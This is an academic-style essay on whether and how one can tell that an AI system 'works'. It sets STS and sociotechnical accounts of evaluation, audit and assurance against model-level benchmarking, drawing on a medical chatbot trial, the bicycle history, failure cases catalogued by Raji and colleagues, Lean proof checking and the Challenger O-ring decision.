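# Does an AI System Work? Sociotechnical Accounts of Evaluation, Audit and Assurance

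## Evaluation, audit and assurance, and the argument at issue

Governments, companies and researchers test artificial intelligence (AI) systems to find out whether they work, and often rely on the results when deciding whether to buy, permit or use one. People disagree about how much these tests can establish, and a trial of medical chatbots shows why. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave three large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) written accounts of ten medical cases, and the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. When members of the British public worked through the same cases with the models' help, they named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, and did worse than a control group whose members used whatever they would normally use at home.

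The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024, and far stronger ones have since replaced them. The participants were also acting out a scenario and were not actually ill. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how a sick person would fare with a current chatbot. They matter here because both parts of the trial used the same models. Many researchers in science and technology studies (STS) argue that no one can say whether those chatbots worked without specifying what they are for, who uses them and how. STS is the social, historical and philosophical study of how people make and use science and technology. If these researchers are right, the consequences extend well beyond medicine, to how governments and companies vouch for AI systems to other people.

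### Three words for checking a system

Evaluation is the broadest of these terms and covers any procedure that produces evidence about how an AI model or system behaves. Running ten medical cases through GPT-4o sixty times each is an evaluation, and so is asking 340 people to consult GPT-4o about those cases. Only the first is a model-level evaluation, which tests a model apart from any particular deployment. The most familiar form of model-level evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with agreed answers that researchers can use to compare models.

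An audit systematically compares how a system behaves with how it should behave, and the auditor usually reports the result to someone else, such as a regulator, a court or the public. This comparison requires a standard, but an evaluation can be done without one. For example, a developer can count how often a chatbot recommends an ambulance without deciding how often it should.

Assurance is evidence and argument meant to give others justified confidence in a system, and it covers how people built the system as well as the results. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, take the distinction between assurance and audit from business accounting. In accounting, an audit checks a firm's statements and records against the activities they represent. Assurance includes that check and also looks at the processes behind the records, for instance by gathering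 employee feedback and examining quality controls.

Kim and colleagues distinguish AI assurance from audit in three ways. Audits assess outcomes, while assurance also covers the process that led to them. Assurance continues throughout a system's life, whereas auditors mostly arrive after deployment. Audits also tend to be punitive, looking for faults and broken rules, while assurance professionals work with the people responsible to reduce the risks. On this account, an audit is a major element of assurance. The third distinction is the weakest, since it concerns tone and habit more than definition, and assurance that could never reach a negative conclusion would give nobody grounds for confidence. Kim and colleagues say they chose the word "assurance" partly to signal a voluntary stance focused on improvement, and they acknowledge that other researchers call much of the same work "audit".

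In their own assurance procedure, an outside assessor maps who is responsible for what, interviews everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects, rates the system against a table of good practice and writes a report with recommendations. The team tried this on a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They take it as a widely accepted premise that a good process causes good outcomes, and did not try to show this themselves. They treat process and outcome as two incomplete signals of quality.

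The stated aim of evaluation, audit and assurance is trust between the public and the organisations that develop or use AI. Readers of an assurance report can rarely repeat the work behind it, so they have to decide whether to rely on it.

### Where "sociotechnical" comes from

The study of people and machines as a single system began in British coal mining. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London was looking for working practices that would raise productivity without much capital spending. The newly nationalised mines had brought in more machinery, but output had not kept pace, men were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism averaged 20%. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that Ken Bamforth, a former miner then training at the Institute, revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and reported an unusual way of working in the Haighmoor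 seam.

Under the prevailing "longwall" method, many men worked together, each on a single task, and supervisors coordinated them. In the Haighmoor, better control of the roof had made "shortwall" working possible. The men there had formed small groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely ran themselves, much as miners had done before mechanization. Trist found low absenteeism, few accidents and high productivity in the new seam, and the industry's usual problems in the conventional parts of the same pit. He proposed treating a workplace as a "socio-technical system" of people and equipment, in which economic performance and job satisfaction depend on how well the two fit together. The first report of the mining research was Trist and Bamforth (1951), *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*.

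The Haighmoor differed from the rest of the pit in its roof and layout as well as its organisation, so comparing them does not show how much of the improvement came from the groups. The comparison is still evidence against the belief Trist was attacking, that a given level of mechanisation leaves only one way to organise the work.

Chen and Metcalf (2024), in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, tell the story differently, with a mine owner who hires the Tavistock researchers because new machines have failed to pay off. Trist, who was there, describes a state-owned industry and an improvement that the miners and their area manager had already made. Chen and Metcalf are more useful on the later history of the word "socio-technical". STS scholars, among them Wiebe Bijker, took it up, dropped the hyphen and gave it a stronger meaning. The Tavistock researchers treated the social and the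 technical as two components that an organisation could match well or badly, whereas STS scholars doubt that anyone can separate the two. In Bijker's history of the bicycle, for example, ideas about how women ought to travel helped shape the designs.

None of this implies that engineers can make a machine work by wishing it so. The claim, as Chen and Metcalf explain it, is that social practices such as peer review and research funding both make technical work possible and set its limits. (Confusingly, management scholars also shorten "socio-technical systems" to STS.)

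Both traditions treat people, organisations and technology as one system whose results no part can explain alone, which is the core meaning of "sociotechnical". *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) gives the example of an algorithm that a government agency uses to look for welfare fraud. Even if the algorithm satisfies a mathematical measure of fairness, fair treatment of citizens still depends on whether officials may depart from its advice and whether a person under suspicion can offer further evidence or appeal.

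### Plans, actions and a photocopier

The STS argument about AI owes much to Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who arrived at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center as a doctoral student in 1979. AI researchers of the time commonly assumed that people act by forming a plan and carrying it out, so a machine that recognised the plan would understand the person. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1987) argued that people act in changing circumstances that they never fully foresee, and that a plan is a "weak" resource they draw on, among others, and does not determine what they do. She used the term "situated actions" for "actions taken in the context of particular, concrete circumstances". By extension, a situated practice is an activity whose course and meaning depend on the particular people, tools and circumstances involved.

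Suchman's example was a photocopier. Xerox had launched a large machine with many functions and advertised it with the promise that users need only press the green button, but customers complained that it was "too complicated". Suchman persuaded her colleagues to install one at the research centre and filmed co-workers trying to use it. They were scientists and engineers, and they had trouble too. Suchman recounts in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007) that she attributed the trouble to users' unfamiliarity with this particular machine, not to a lack of technical sophistication. She concluded that no improvement to the instructions would spare a newcomer the work of making sense of it.

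Her colleagues built a computerised "expert" helper for the copier, on the assumption that users follow plans. Suchman filmed a second series of attempts, some by eminent computer scientists. The helper could register only actions that changed the state of the machine, so it could not detect that a user was puzzled or had misunderstood an instruction until the user pressed something. Suchman describes the study as a kind of uncontrolled laboratory inquiry into people following instructions, rather than into ordinary office work. It shows in detail how a design that looks complete to its makers can fail when someone else uses it, but it does not measure how often plans fail.

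In the 1985 research report behind the book, Suchman compared a plan to a map. A map can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can see it, but the map is useful only after the traveller has worked out how it corresponds to the terrain, which cannot be done from the map alone. One can extend the comparison to tests. The designers of a benchmark write down in advance what users will ask and what a good answer looks like, but somebody still has to work out how this corresponds to what users do.

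Marres and Sormani (2023), in *Testing 'AI'*, apply the critique to machine learning. Marres argues that when computer scientists say a model grasps context, the context they mean is earlier text or images in which an expression occurred. That leaves out much of what a sociologist would count as the situation, such as bodies, objects and the other people present. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, applied the idea to the makers of AI. They interviewed 14 people involved in designing and governing systems to combat human trafficking, and found that institution and profession shaped which concerns people recognised as ethical problems.

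### The view under challenge

The opposing view is that performance is a property of the model, and that a good enough test will reveal it. This view has a lot in its favour, because a trained model is a file of numbers that is the same wherever it runs, and a team that repeats a benchmark under the same settings should get much the same score. Developers can therefore use tests to compare models. Testing also lets them find faults before anyone comes to harm, whereas a study of real use has to wait until the system is in use or close to it. People who hold this view can accept that users get poor results from good tools. They attribute those results to the users or the setting and assess the tool separately, much as a mechanic can test a car's brakes without assessing the driver.

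They also argue that the chatbot trial calls for a harder test. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's opening message gave only part of the information needed. A better model would have asked for the rest, and a test can measure whether a model asks. On this reading, the 94.9% came from a test that was too easy. Low scores can mislead too. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) revisits a published finding that chatbots underestimate how urgently patients need care. The researchers compared exam-style questions with patient-style messages and found that the format accounted for part of the measured failure. One of their comparisons changed the models' standing instructions along with the format, so it cannot separate the two effects. Still, if a clumsy test can hide what a model can do, better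 testing looks like the natural response.

Some observers add that large models have made Suchman's objection outdated. Marres and Sormani cite the computer scientist Percy Liang on these models' ability to learn new tasks from context. They also cite Harry Collins, himself an STS scholar, who wrote in 2018 that engagement with the internet had partly resolved AI's problem with social context.

### The argument in four steps

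According to the sociotechnical argument, "works" does not name a stable property of a model, even if models have such properties and tests measure some of them.

1. *People can judge whether a system works only relative to a purpose and a practice of use.* An AI system, as Chen and Metcalf put it, can be "perfectly functional yet fail at the point of use". As a means of answering written case questions, the chatbots in the trial did very well at naming conditions. As a means of helping a layperson work out what might be wrong, they did worse than the alternatives people already had at home. STS scholars speak here of interpretive flexibility, the fact that different groups can see the same device as a different thing, and so as a success or a failure.

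2. *A test made elsewhere bears on that use only if someone judges the two alike in the respects that matter.* This step from a test result to a claim about use is called projection. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes one respect in which medical tests and medical use differ. A benchmark supplies the case ready-made, while a patient arrives with worries and fragments that somebody must first turn into a case. Doctors do this by taking a history, and it counts for a great deal. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the history alone agreed with the finally accepted one in 66. Anyone who cites a benchmark score in favour of offering a chatbot to patients has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the model can manage this stage too.

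3. *Assurance is a statement about use on which others rely.* "This model named a relevant condition in 94.9% of responses" reports an evaluation. "This chatbot is fit to advise the public" is assurance, and a health service that accepts it will put patients in front of the chatbot on the strength of it.

4. *So evidence about the model alone cannot be enough for assurance.* The people who rely on assurance want to know about a use, and a test of the model reaches that use only by way of a judgement that test and use are alike. That judgement needs grounds of its own. Some of them must come from the use itself, since nobody can tell whether two things are alike by examining only one of them.

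The conclusion is that model-level tests alone are not enough for assurance, though they may be a part of it, even an indispensable part. A defender of such tests could reject the opening premise and insist that some kinds of working, such as adding numbers correctly, are the same for every purpose. Or they could accept every premise and reply that, for many properties, the test so clearly resembles the use that the extra judgement takes no effort.

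## What it means to say that an AI system works

The sociotechnical argument begins with the claim that people can judge whether a system works only relative to a purpose and a practice of use. This claim owes much to a history of the bicycle in Pinch and Bijker's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). Pinch and Bijker wanted sociologists to study machines in the way they had begun to study scientific theories. They criticized historians of technology for writing mostly about successful inventions and explaining their success by their merits. They cite a count that found only nine articles on failed innovations in 25 volumes of the journal *Technology and Culture*.

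Pinch and Bijker argued that the success of a device is "precisely what needs to be explained", so it cannot also serve as the explanation. One of their examples is Bakelite, an early plastic. For some ten years after the process became public in 1909, hardly anyone saw Bakelite as a marvel, though histories of plastics often open with its fine properties as if its success followed from them. Its prospects got worse during the First World War. In 1918 a surplus of phenol, which manufacturers needed to make Bakelite, brought the price down far enough for Bakelite to compete with materials such as celluloid. No one knows whether it would have become prominent otherwise.

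They make this point about "success", and later STS scholars often make it about "working", but the two words mean different things. Cheap phenol can explain why Bakelite sold, but it doesn't affect whether the resin hardens.

### One bicycle, two machines

The longer example is the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, known as the Ordinary or penny-farthing. Pinch and Bijker describe how it was seen by its "relevant social groups", each a set of people who attach the same meaning to a device. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, a later summary of the method, explains that a researcher finds these groups by looking for people who speak of the device in the same way. For the Ordinary, the groups included manufacturers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling.

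To athletic young men, the Ordinary was a "Macho machine" for impressing ladies. To women it was an "Unsafe machine" that caught their skirts and often threw them. If the big front wheel hit a brick, the rider usually went over the handlebars. This is a clear example of interpretive flexibility, since the same machine succeeded for one group and failed for another. The later summary concludes that "There is not one artifact; there are many." The two views also led to different designs. Some makers built even higher front wheels, while others lowered the wheel and moved the saddle back, as in Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879.

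That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Pinch and Bijker quote one rider who had been an enthusiast for the Ordinary but still admitted that only "comparatively young and athletic men" could manage it. Fans and critics seem to have agreed that the machine threw people but disagreed about how much that counted against it.

Such disagreements usually end, which Pinch and Bijker call "closure". Sometimes people just declare the problem solved. An advertisement for a bicycle called the Facile promised "almost absolute safety", although engineers of the time knew that its height and the rider's forward position were hazards. Pinch and Bijker call this rhetorical closure and find it in science too. In 1967 a dispute began over the physicist Robert Dicke's claim that the Sun is wider at its equator than from pole to pole, which threatened one of the main successes of Einstein's theory of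 gravity. A contrary measurement by Henry Hill in effect ended the dispute. People cited it whenever the question came up, and nobody explored its possible loopholes. According to Pinch and Bijker, such decisive-looking results tend to persuade the wider community more than the specialists. AI buyers who know only a benchmark's headline score are in much the same position as the wider community.

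Closure can also come from redefining the problem that a technology is meant to solve. Dunlop offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration. Most engineers considered it a monstrosity, the public laughed at how it looked, and sporting cyclists on high wheels did not think vibration was a problem. When air tyres appeared on a racing bicycle, the crowd at the track jeered until the bicycle outpaced all its rivals. Soon handicappers had to give high-wheelers a considerable start against air-tyred machines, and before long no serious racer used anything else. Cyclists and the public had accepted the tyre as a way of going fast.

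The design that eventually became standard, the "safety bicycle", had low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres. In *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, Rosen says the whole process took nineteen years. Pinch and Bijker stress that the air tyre's route to acceptance was not inevitable. People could have valued speed less, or objected that a race track is a poor guide to ordinary roads. Pinch and Bijker describe racing as a form of testing, and critics now raise the same objection to AI benchmarks, that performance on the test is a poor guide to performance in ordinary use.

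The air tyre also shows the limits of the groups' influence. They made speed the standard for judging the tyre, but they did not decide who won the race. The crowd expected the tyre to lose, and if it had been slow, judging it by speed would have led people to reject it.

### A weak thesis and a strong one

One can draw a weak thesis or a strong one from this history. The weak thesis is that the criteria of success depend on a purpose and on conditions of use. Once someone has specified these, whether the device meets the criteria is a matter of fact, and everyone concerned can be wrong about it. The strong thesis is that there is no fact about whether a device works beyond what the relevant groups come to accept.

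STS scholars fall roughly into three groups. Brey, in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, calls one "strong social constructivism" and places Pinch, Bijker, Harry Collins and Steve Woolgar in it. Its members attribute no properties, powers or effects to a technology itself, and hold that even the way a device works is open to interpretation. "Mild" constructivists such as Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman do attribute properties and effects to technologies, usually relative to a social setting. Followers of actor-network theory, which Bruno Latour and Michel Callon helped to develop, regard artefacts as both real and constructed, since artefacts get their properties from a network that contains things as well as people (Brey 2005).

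Brey took the distinction between mild and strong from Sergio Sismondo, who does not put Pinch and Bijker on the strong side. Their article supports both readings. Much of the bicycle history needs only the mild thesis, but they also write that researchers have shown scientific knowledge to be "thoroughly socially constituted".

Most writers who apply these ideas to AI do not need the strong thesis. When Chen and Metcalf describe a system as "perfectly functional" yet failing at the point of use, they assume that it has functions. Suchman's account of the photocopier helper depends on the machine's inability to detect a puzzled user, whatever anyone thought of it. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, who uses constructivism to argue for democratic control of technology, needs only the mild version, according to Brey. Only writers such as Woolgar, who treat a technology as a text with no correct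 reading, need the strong thesis.

The four-step argument needs only the weak thesis, and the strong one would undermine it, because assurance is supposed to give people *justified* confidence. If a system works whenever the relevant groups accept that it does, then a report that it works becomes true by persuading them. The Facile, for example, would have become safe as soon as enough people believed the advertisement. An assessor who discovered a hidden fault would be mistaken until others agreed.

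### Defining functionality, and cataloguing its absence

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that companies, policymakers and even AI's critics debate whether systems are fair or explainable while assuming that the systems do what their makers promise, which many do not. Michigan's MIDAS system, for example, wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases as unemployment benefit fraud. Brian Russell, one of the people accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

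Raji and colleagues consider three definitions of functionality:

- *Fitness for the product's intended use.* They take this from a dictionary and find it incomplete, because some intended uses are impossible.
- *Living up to the vendor's claims.* A vendor may choose a specification that does not solve the buyer's problem, and then meet it.
- *Meeting the expectations of stakeholders.* This is too broad, because it brings in wider ethical concerns along with performance.

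Raji and colleagues adopt none of these definitions and classify failures instead. Their objection to the dictionary definition is the least convincing of the three, since a product sold for an impossible use is plainly unfit for that use. The definition's only problem is that it does not distinguish a bad product from an impossible task. Raji and colleagues wanted to show that AI products often fail as a plain matter of fact, yet every definition they considered refers to somebody's use, claim or expectation, and so presupposes the weak thesis.

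Raji and colleagues based their classification on a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, crowdsourced from journalism professionals. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology was supposed to be AI, machine learning or "data-driven" and the reported harm came from a failure of that technology. They tagged each case with a cause, then merged and regrouped the tags over several rounds. Because they selected for failure, their sample can't be used to estimate how often AI fails, and the cases predate today's systems. They also concentrated on the artefact's own part in each failure and set aside failures of the surrounding infrastructure or environment. On the sociotechnical view, the two are hard to separate, and their examples often involve both.

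Raji and colleagues identify four classes of failure. The first is *impossible tasks*, which include much predictive policing. To forecast crime, a developer would need accurate records of when and where crimes happen. Police data instead reflect which victims come forward and where officers choose to look, and Raji and colleagues conclude that the necessary data will never exist.

*Engineering failures* lie in a system's design, implementation or missing safety features. In 2011 Idaho began building a formula to limit Medicaid assistance (publicly funded health care) for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. When some of them reported sudden, drastic cuts, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho asked how the state calculated the allowances and learned only that the method was a trade secret. A court later ordered the state to disclose it. It emerged that the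 developers had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of entry errors and data that made no sense, and had built the formula on the rest.

*Post-deployment failures* come from conditions, attackers or users that the system's designers did not plan for. In one year, Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches, which greatly raised the chance of a false match.

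Finally, *communication failures* occur when sellers overstate or misdescribe what a product can do. In 2018 the ACLU of Northern California used Amazon's facial recognition service, Rekognition, to compare members of Congress with a database of mugshots. At the default setting, it wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon answered that police should use a confidence threshold of 95% or 99%, but it had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%. At least one police client said it had not known to change the default.

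A better photograph in Las Vegas and a higher threshold in the Rekognition test would have changed the results without any change to the model. Any explanation of what went wrong in either case has to include how people used the system or what the seller told them.

People often say that a system works without saying for what purpose, though an engineer might expect every specification to state one. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese into English as accurately as humans do. Outside researchers found that this claim depended on the test conditions. It no longer held when the evaluators could see the surrounding sentences, or when the system was compared with expert translators.

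### Can failure be shown empirically?

Raji and colleagues accept that stakeholders differ over what counts as accurate and what to expect of a product, and that these views can be disputed. They add that it is often easier to measure whether a product meets claims about its performance, and that criticism based on measurement is hard to dismiss. Some of their cases support this. For example, a facial recognition pilot by New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) had a reported error rate of 100%, which is a failure by any standard a buyer might choose.

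In harder cases, people disagree about how accurate a system is, and may even have no way to reach agreement, although there is a fact to agree on. In 2015 the Educational Testing Service used voice recognition to look for foreign students in Britain who had paid someone else to sit their English exam. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as "invalid", and the Home Office began cancelling visas. There was a fact about who had sat each exam, but experts consulted by the National Union of Students and by the Home Office disagreed about how often the method was wrong. Their estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If those figures describe the share of "invalid" labels that were wrong, between about 340 and about 10,000 accusations were false.

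Their findings therefore conflict with the strong thesis. The MTA continued its programme despite the reported error rate, so it had in effect accepted the system, yet Raji and colleagues still count it as a failure. A strong constructivist could answer that the debate had not yet reached closure, because critics were still objecting. But then whether a system with no correct results works would depend on how long its critics keep objecting, which is hard to believe.

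### The charge of relativism

Critics have accused constructivism of relativism for decades. If acceptance makes a device work, they argue, then astrology works wherever everyone believes in it, and nobody has grounds for telling a vendor that a popular product is broken.

STS scholars usually reply, as Bijker (1990) does in *Do not despair*, that the relativism is a method and implies no position about what exists. Researchers should explain winning and losing beliefs in the same way, a rule called symmetry. An article in Physics World illustrates the reason with the search for the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's movement through it, and Michelson seems to have suspected a fault in the experiment. Dayton Miller thought that Einstein's special relativity was wrong, and won a prize from the American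 Association for the Advancement of Science for his own measurements. A historian who explains the outcome by pointing out that Einstein was right relies on knowledge that nobody in the dispute had. The explanation would be circular, because it assumes the outcome it is meant to explain.

That is a good defence of a way of writing history, but it gives up the strong thesis as a claim about the world. A historian who declines to judge whether Bakelite was a good plastic has not shown that the question has no answer. Brey also points out that sociologists think they can leave reality out because they conjecture that it plays little or no part in settling controversies. The air tyre's victory on the track counts against that conjecture. People who must decide whether to use a system cannot withhold judgement as the historian does. A historian can study why a hospital bought a chatbot without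 judging whether it works, but the hospital must make that judgement to decide whether to buy it.

Constructivists also reply that a constructed meaning is not one that individuals can change at will. Bijker argues that after closure, groups have invested so much in a device that its meaning is very hard to change. This answers the complaint that anything goes, but not the complaint that what everybody accepts may be false. Entrenchment would make such an error harder to correct.

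In 1991 the political theorist Langdon Winner added the moral objection that constructivists avoid taking evaluative positions and tend to study the groups that help shape a technology while overlooking the people it affects. Brey thinks most of Winner's criticisms concern the narrow scope of constructivist studies rather than their method, and notes that constructivists later paid more attention to excluded groups. Bijker hoped that showing how things could have been otherwise would encourage citizens to take control of technology. Brey finds no convincing evidence that constructivist studies systematically favour the less privileged, and cites examples, collected by Sheila Jasanoff, of powerful actors using such studies for their own ends.

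Who counts as a relevant group is a pressing question for AI, because many systems make decisions about people who never chose them. On the strong thesis, the people MIDAS falsely accused had to win recognition as a relevant group before their experience could count against the system. On the weak thesis, they could be right from the start that MIDAS did not work, because it was supposed to find fraud and they had not committed any.

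### Inferring criminality from faces

In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper that claimed to predict criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias". Raji and colleagues treat this as a conceptually impossible task, meaning that no system could ever do it. They cite an open letter in which the Coalition for Critical Technology argued that appearance and propensity to commit crime can be related only through bias in the category of "criminality" itself.

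The weak thesis is consistent with this verdict, even though the verdict seems to hold in every context, because the task already includes a purpose. Every system fails for the purpose of telling from faces who is disposed to crime, and the weak thesis does not imply that there is a device for every purpose.

A classifier of this kind might still do well on a benchmark without detecting a criminal disposition in anybody. If developers trained it on police photographs and ordinary portraits, it could learn to tell the two kinds of picture apart, or to recognise the sort of person whom police tend to arrest. It could even beat chance on a fair sample, because faces indicate age and sex, and offending rates differ by both. A sociologist might find such a classifier useful for studying whom the police arrest, and one could say that it works for that purpose.

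The classifier is a problem for the strong thesis. If police, courts and vendors all came to trust it, a strong constructivist would have to say that it worked, and that phrenology, the reading of character from the shape of the skull, worked in its day. The constructivist could retreat to claiming only that people *took* them to work, but that gives up the strong thesis and returns to the historian's method. Yet the critics' argument against the classifier is also constructivist. They argue that "criminal" is a label that biased institutions attach to people, not a trait that a camera could detect. Studying how people made a category can therefore show that a machine built on it is bound to fail.

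Raji and colleagues warn that such arguments can rest on philosophical or morally contested grounds, which makes them hard to use in practice. They add that critics may also need evidence of more ordinary failures.

### Computer-checked proof

Mathematics offers the strongest case for the view that whether a system works depends on the system alone. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI system writes a proof in a formal language, and a small core program called the kernel checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem as formally stated follows from the axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof, who runs the check or how the theorem will be used.

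The kernel checks the formal statement it receives, but a person has to judge whether that statement says what mathematicians meant. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) cites work arguing that Lean's approval of an AI system's formal version does not guarantee a correct proof in ordinary language. Its title refers to another gap, between the formal proofs that agents produce and the ones that people would prefer. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, also distinguishes whether the kernel accepts code from whether others can read, maintain and reuse it. These gaps limit what a check establishes, but whether a proof is correct, given the statement and the rules, does not depend on any group's opinion.

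The most public dispute about AI in mathematics is over whether proving theorems is the right goal for AI. On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). The medallists objected that a solution is "only a tool and proxy" for what mathematicians chiefly want, which is to understand the concepts involved. They did not deny that AI can solve major open problems.

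Liu (2026), in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, sets out the Fields medallists' reasoning at greater length. Famous problems have served mathematicians as landmarks. Solving one has usually meant finding a new idea, which others then explained in talks, simplified and eventually taught to students. If AI companies use the number of solved problems as a benchmark, they may increase that number without producing the new ideas it used to indicate. The medallists also complained that companies announce some solutions too hastily to write them up properly, extract the new ideas or credit earlier work.

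Other mathematicians disagreed with them about the goal. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, describes a spectrum from mathematicians who want above all to solve problems, and value understanding as a means, to those who want above all to understand, and value problems as a means. He did not want to tell a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. Timothy Nguyen, whose employer, Google DeepMind, has an interest in the matter, argued in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that ideas of understanding, and even of valid proof, have changed before and will change again. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) shares the worry about rushed results but rejects the idea that aiming AI at famous problems is harmful in itself, since anyone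 with access to the models can now do it. That argument shows that the practice will be hard to stop, but not that it is harmless.

The medallists, Gowers and Nguyen could all accept every step of the same proof and still disagree about whether the system that produced it works as a contribution to mathematics. Their disagreement would be a case of interpretive flexibility with the technical facts held fixed, which closely fits the weak thesis. Nguyen's remark that standards of proof evolve, which a strong constructivist might cite, does not establish strong constructivism. Mathematicians can adopt new rules, but once they have chosen them, they cannot make an invalid step valid by agreeing to accept it.

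This also gives some support to defenders of model-level tests, because a test can establish for everyone, whatever they want from mathematics, that a system proves formal statements of a given kind. The first step of the argument is therefore true of the judgement that a system *works*, meaning that it serves some purpose well enough to use, but not of every property that bears on that judgement. Some properties, such as the correctness of a formal proof, stay the same from one use to the next.

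## How a test result is carried over to real use

A proof that Lean has accepted stays correct wherever anyone uses it, but most test results people rely on are less likely to hold outside the test. A hospital uses a benchmark score to judge how a system will work for its own patients, who were not part of the test, and a space agency studies past launches to decide about tomorrow's. Both rely on projection, the second step of the sociotechnical argument. As Rooksby, Rouncefield and Sommerville note in *Testing in the Wild*, Trevor Pinch, co-author of the bicycle history, argued in a 1993 article that testing in any situation involves projection.

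Pinch sorted tests by when people carry them out. In prospective testing, engineers try a technology before it goes into use and project forward to how it will perform. In current testing, they inspect a technology already in use and project from the parts or moments they checked to the rest. In retrospective testing, investigators recreate some of what happened in a failure and project backwards to the event itself.

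Projection is usually more ordinary than this suggests. Rooksby and colleagues watched a small software company test a server that had to send one message to many mobile devices at once. The programmers guessed that their customer had about 1,000 users. They began with 5,000 simulated connections, partly because five people were free to run the test and each could simulate 1,000. When that worked, they doubled the load. Testing well beyond the expected use is a sensible way to allow for a bad guess, but it protects only against the differences that the testers thought of. For example, phones simulated on an office computer don't lose their signal in a tunnel, as real phones can.

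### Cold rubber

One of Pinch's two cases was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Its booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had found signs that gas had leaked past a ring on earlier flights. The worst leak followed a launch at 53°F (12°C), the coldest until then. The forecast for Challenger was far colder, and the evening before the launch the engineers advised NASA not to fly below 53°F. But gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, so NASA's managers doubted that cold was to blame, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

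Everyone in that discussion was projecting from the same flights. The engineers thought the cold made the next launch unlike the others, while the managers thought it was similar enough. A presidential commission later counted the undamaged flights as well. It found O-ring damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. That count would have greatly strengthened the engineers' case. But no shuttle had launched anywhere near freezing, and no one could determine from the flight data alone how the seals would behave at that temperature.

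The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, carried out the most famous retrospective test. He clamped a piece of O-ring rubber, dipped it in iced water in front of the cameras and showed that it was slow to spring back. Harry Collins distinguishes "trying", which explores a technology's limits, from "showing", which demonstrates a result to an audience. Feynman was showing, since Thiokol's engineers already knew that cold had this effect on the rubber. Although a glass of water is very different from a rocket joint, cold stiffens the rubber in both, so much of the projection from one to the other was easy. But the demonstration could not establish the temperature at which a joint would fail.

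Since no two situations are identical, a critic can always find some difference between a test and a use. *The Naked Launch*, a set of teaching notes on Collins and Pinch's account of the accident, warns that requiring the two to be identical would rule out every comparison. Collins and Pinch also think it wrong to hold engineers to absolute certainty. A useful objection must name a particular difference and give a reason to think it matters. Thiokol's engineers did both when they pointed to the cold and explained what it does to rubber.

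### A trial with an excuse

Pinch's other case was clinical budgeting, in which doctors and managers would agree in advance what each clinical team could spend. This was meant to give doctors a reason to weigh costs. In 1979 Iden Wickings, a former health service administrator, began a government-funded trial of it in three districts of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Pinch, Malcolm Ashmore and Michael Mulkay describe the trial in a chapter of *Shaping Technology/Building Society*, edited by Bijker and Law (1992).

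Managers in East Birmingham did not cooperate, and Wickings's team abandoned the trial there. Oldham and Southend made less progress than the team had expected. The researchers looked at spending on drugs, X-rays and supplies, and compared overall use of resources with that in control districts, but found no firm evidence that doctors had changed their practice. In their report, they blamed the setting, since the NHS had been going through a reorganisation on top of the usual staff changes and industrial action. A group appointed to evaluate the trial concluded that "in principle" the system had all the right ingredients, and recommended spreading it through the health service.

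The excuse is partly valid, because the reorganisation may have kept the scheme from operating at all. If the control districts were going through the same reorganisation, the comparison allowed for its general effect on spending but not for this possibility. In that case, though, the trial had not tested clinical budgeting, so it gave no support to the evaluators' recommendation either. The recommendation also assumed that the NHS would soon be calmer. If staff changes and strikes were usual, as the report said, any district that adopted the scheme later would face them too.

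The report listed seven grounds for encouragement, including that ward sisters in Southend enjoyed holding budgets. According to the sociologists, five of the seven showed only that the trial had persuaded important people of its success. One evaluator told the sociologists that the group "got too close" to Wickings and ended up helping him improve the design.

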